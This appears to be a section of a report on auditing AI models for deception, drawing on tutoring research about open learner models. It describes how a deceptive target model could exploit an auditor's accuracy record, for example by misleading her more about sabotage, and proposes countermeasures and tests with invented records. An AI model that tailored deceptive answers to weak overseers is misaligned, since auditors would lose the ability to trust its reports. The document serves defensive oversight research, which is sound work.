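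If a model contradicts itself while researchers are altering it, an auditor can treat the contradiction as a lead to investigate. A consistent story should not count as evidence that the model is honest until researchers have shown that deceptive models usually fail to produce one. They could test this in an auditing game with honest and deceptive target models. In some of the interventions, the researcher should announce a change but make none, to show how readily each model invents an effect.

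### Tutors that show students their own records

Tutoring researchers have long debated who should see a system's model of a student. An open learner model is one the student can inspect. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (Conati, Porayska-Pomsta and Mavrikis, 2018) describes three kinds: scrutable models, which students can only view; negotiable models, which they can challenge; and editable models, which they can change directly.

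Mabbott and Bull built a negotiable system, in which a student who disagrees with an estimate of their knowledge can propose a different one. The system then shows its evidence, such as earlier answers that suggest a misconception. If the student still disagrees, the system gives them questions on that point, and they can change the estimate by answering well.

Letting students see their records can help them learn. Conati and colleagues describe a trial of TARDIS, a program that coaches young people for job interviews and shows them its assessment of their voice, gaze and gestures. Of 28 participants aged 16 to 18, the 14 who saw these assessments improved significantly in key behaviours compared with the other 14. In a system by Long and Aleven, students rated their own knowledge before seeing its knowledge-tracing estimates, and learned more as a result.

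Giving students more control is not always better. In Mabbott and Bull's small comparison, students liked the editable version least because they did not trust their own judgement. However, a later editable system that gave students detailed support did improve learning.

A student may be allowed to see a record but not understand it. Khosravi, Buckingham Shum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in education*, list questions that a learner should be able to answer, including what data the system keeps, where it came from and how the system draws conclusions from it. They prefer the word "scrutable" to "transparent" partly because finding the answers takes effort.

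*Human Knowledge and AI Knowledge* (Kwon and Demidov, 2024) describes a dashboard, designed by Yida Chen and colleagues, that shows users what a chatbot has inferred about them. Chen's team built it partly because models may give worse answers to people who seem less educated. Auditors could use a similar dashboard to see what a target model has inferred about them, but they would need to check it, as they would any tool that reads activations.

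### Who should see an auditor's record

An audit tool may keep a record of an auditor's accuracy, but the record should be visible only to the auditor and not to the target model. This rule is an inference from research on students and on manipulative models, and no known experiment has tested it in audits.

Suppose Lena has judged 20 practice models for flattery and 20 for sabotage, and half the models in each set had the behaviour. She judged 18 correctly for flattery and 11 for sabotage. Guessing would get about ten right in each set. Lena can use these scores to decide when to ask for a second opinion. Seeing them may also correct her confidence, as seeing their own scores did for the people in Chromik and colleagues' loan experiment. The tool should ask her to estimate her accuracy before showing her the scores.

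An auditor should be able to negotiate changes to her record but not edit it herself, because the organisation will use it to assign audits. If she thinks the sabotage score is unfair, the tool should show her the cases behind it and give her new ones with known answers.

The same record would show a deceptive target that Lena is easier to mislead about sabotage than about flattery. The organisation should therefore keep the record out of the target's prompts, any files the target can open and any data that might later be used to train it. Any AI tutor that adapts its help to Lena's record should be a different model from the target. She would lose the possible benefit of having the target teach her about itself, but that benefit is doubtful while models can accurately describe so little of their own workings. A model that only teaches chess could reasonably see its student's record, since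 the student can check its advice by playing.

The target can still learn about Lena from her questions even if the record is hidden. A separate program could reword her questions in a standard style and start a new conversation for each test. This would make long, adaptive conversations impossible, so it suits the final checks in an audit better than early exploration.

An organisation could also give a target an invented record to test whether it would exploit a real one. In some runs the record would describe an auditor who tests every explanation by experiment, and in others an auditor who never does. The organisation would ask the target the same questions about its behaviour in every run and check the answers by experiment. Less accurate answers to the auditor who never tests explanations would be a serious warning. If the answers were equally accurate, the organisation should still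 keep real records private, because the target may have recognised the invented ones as a test.
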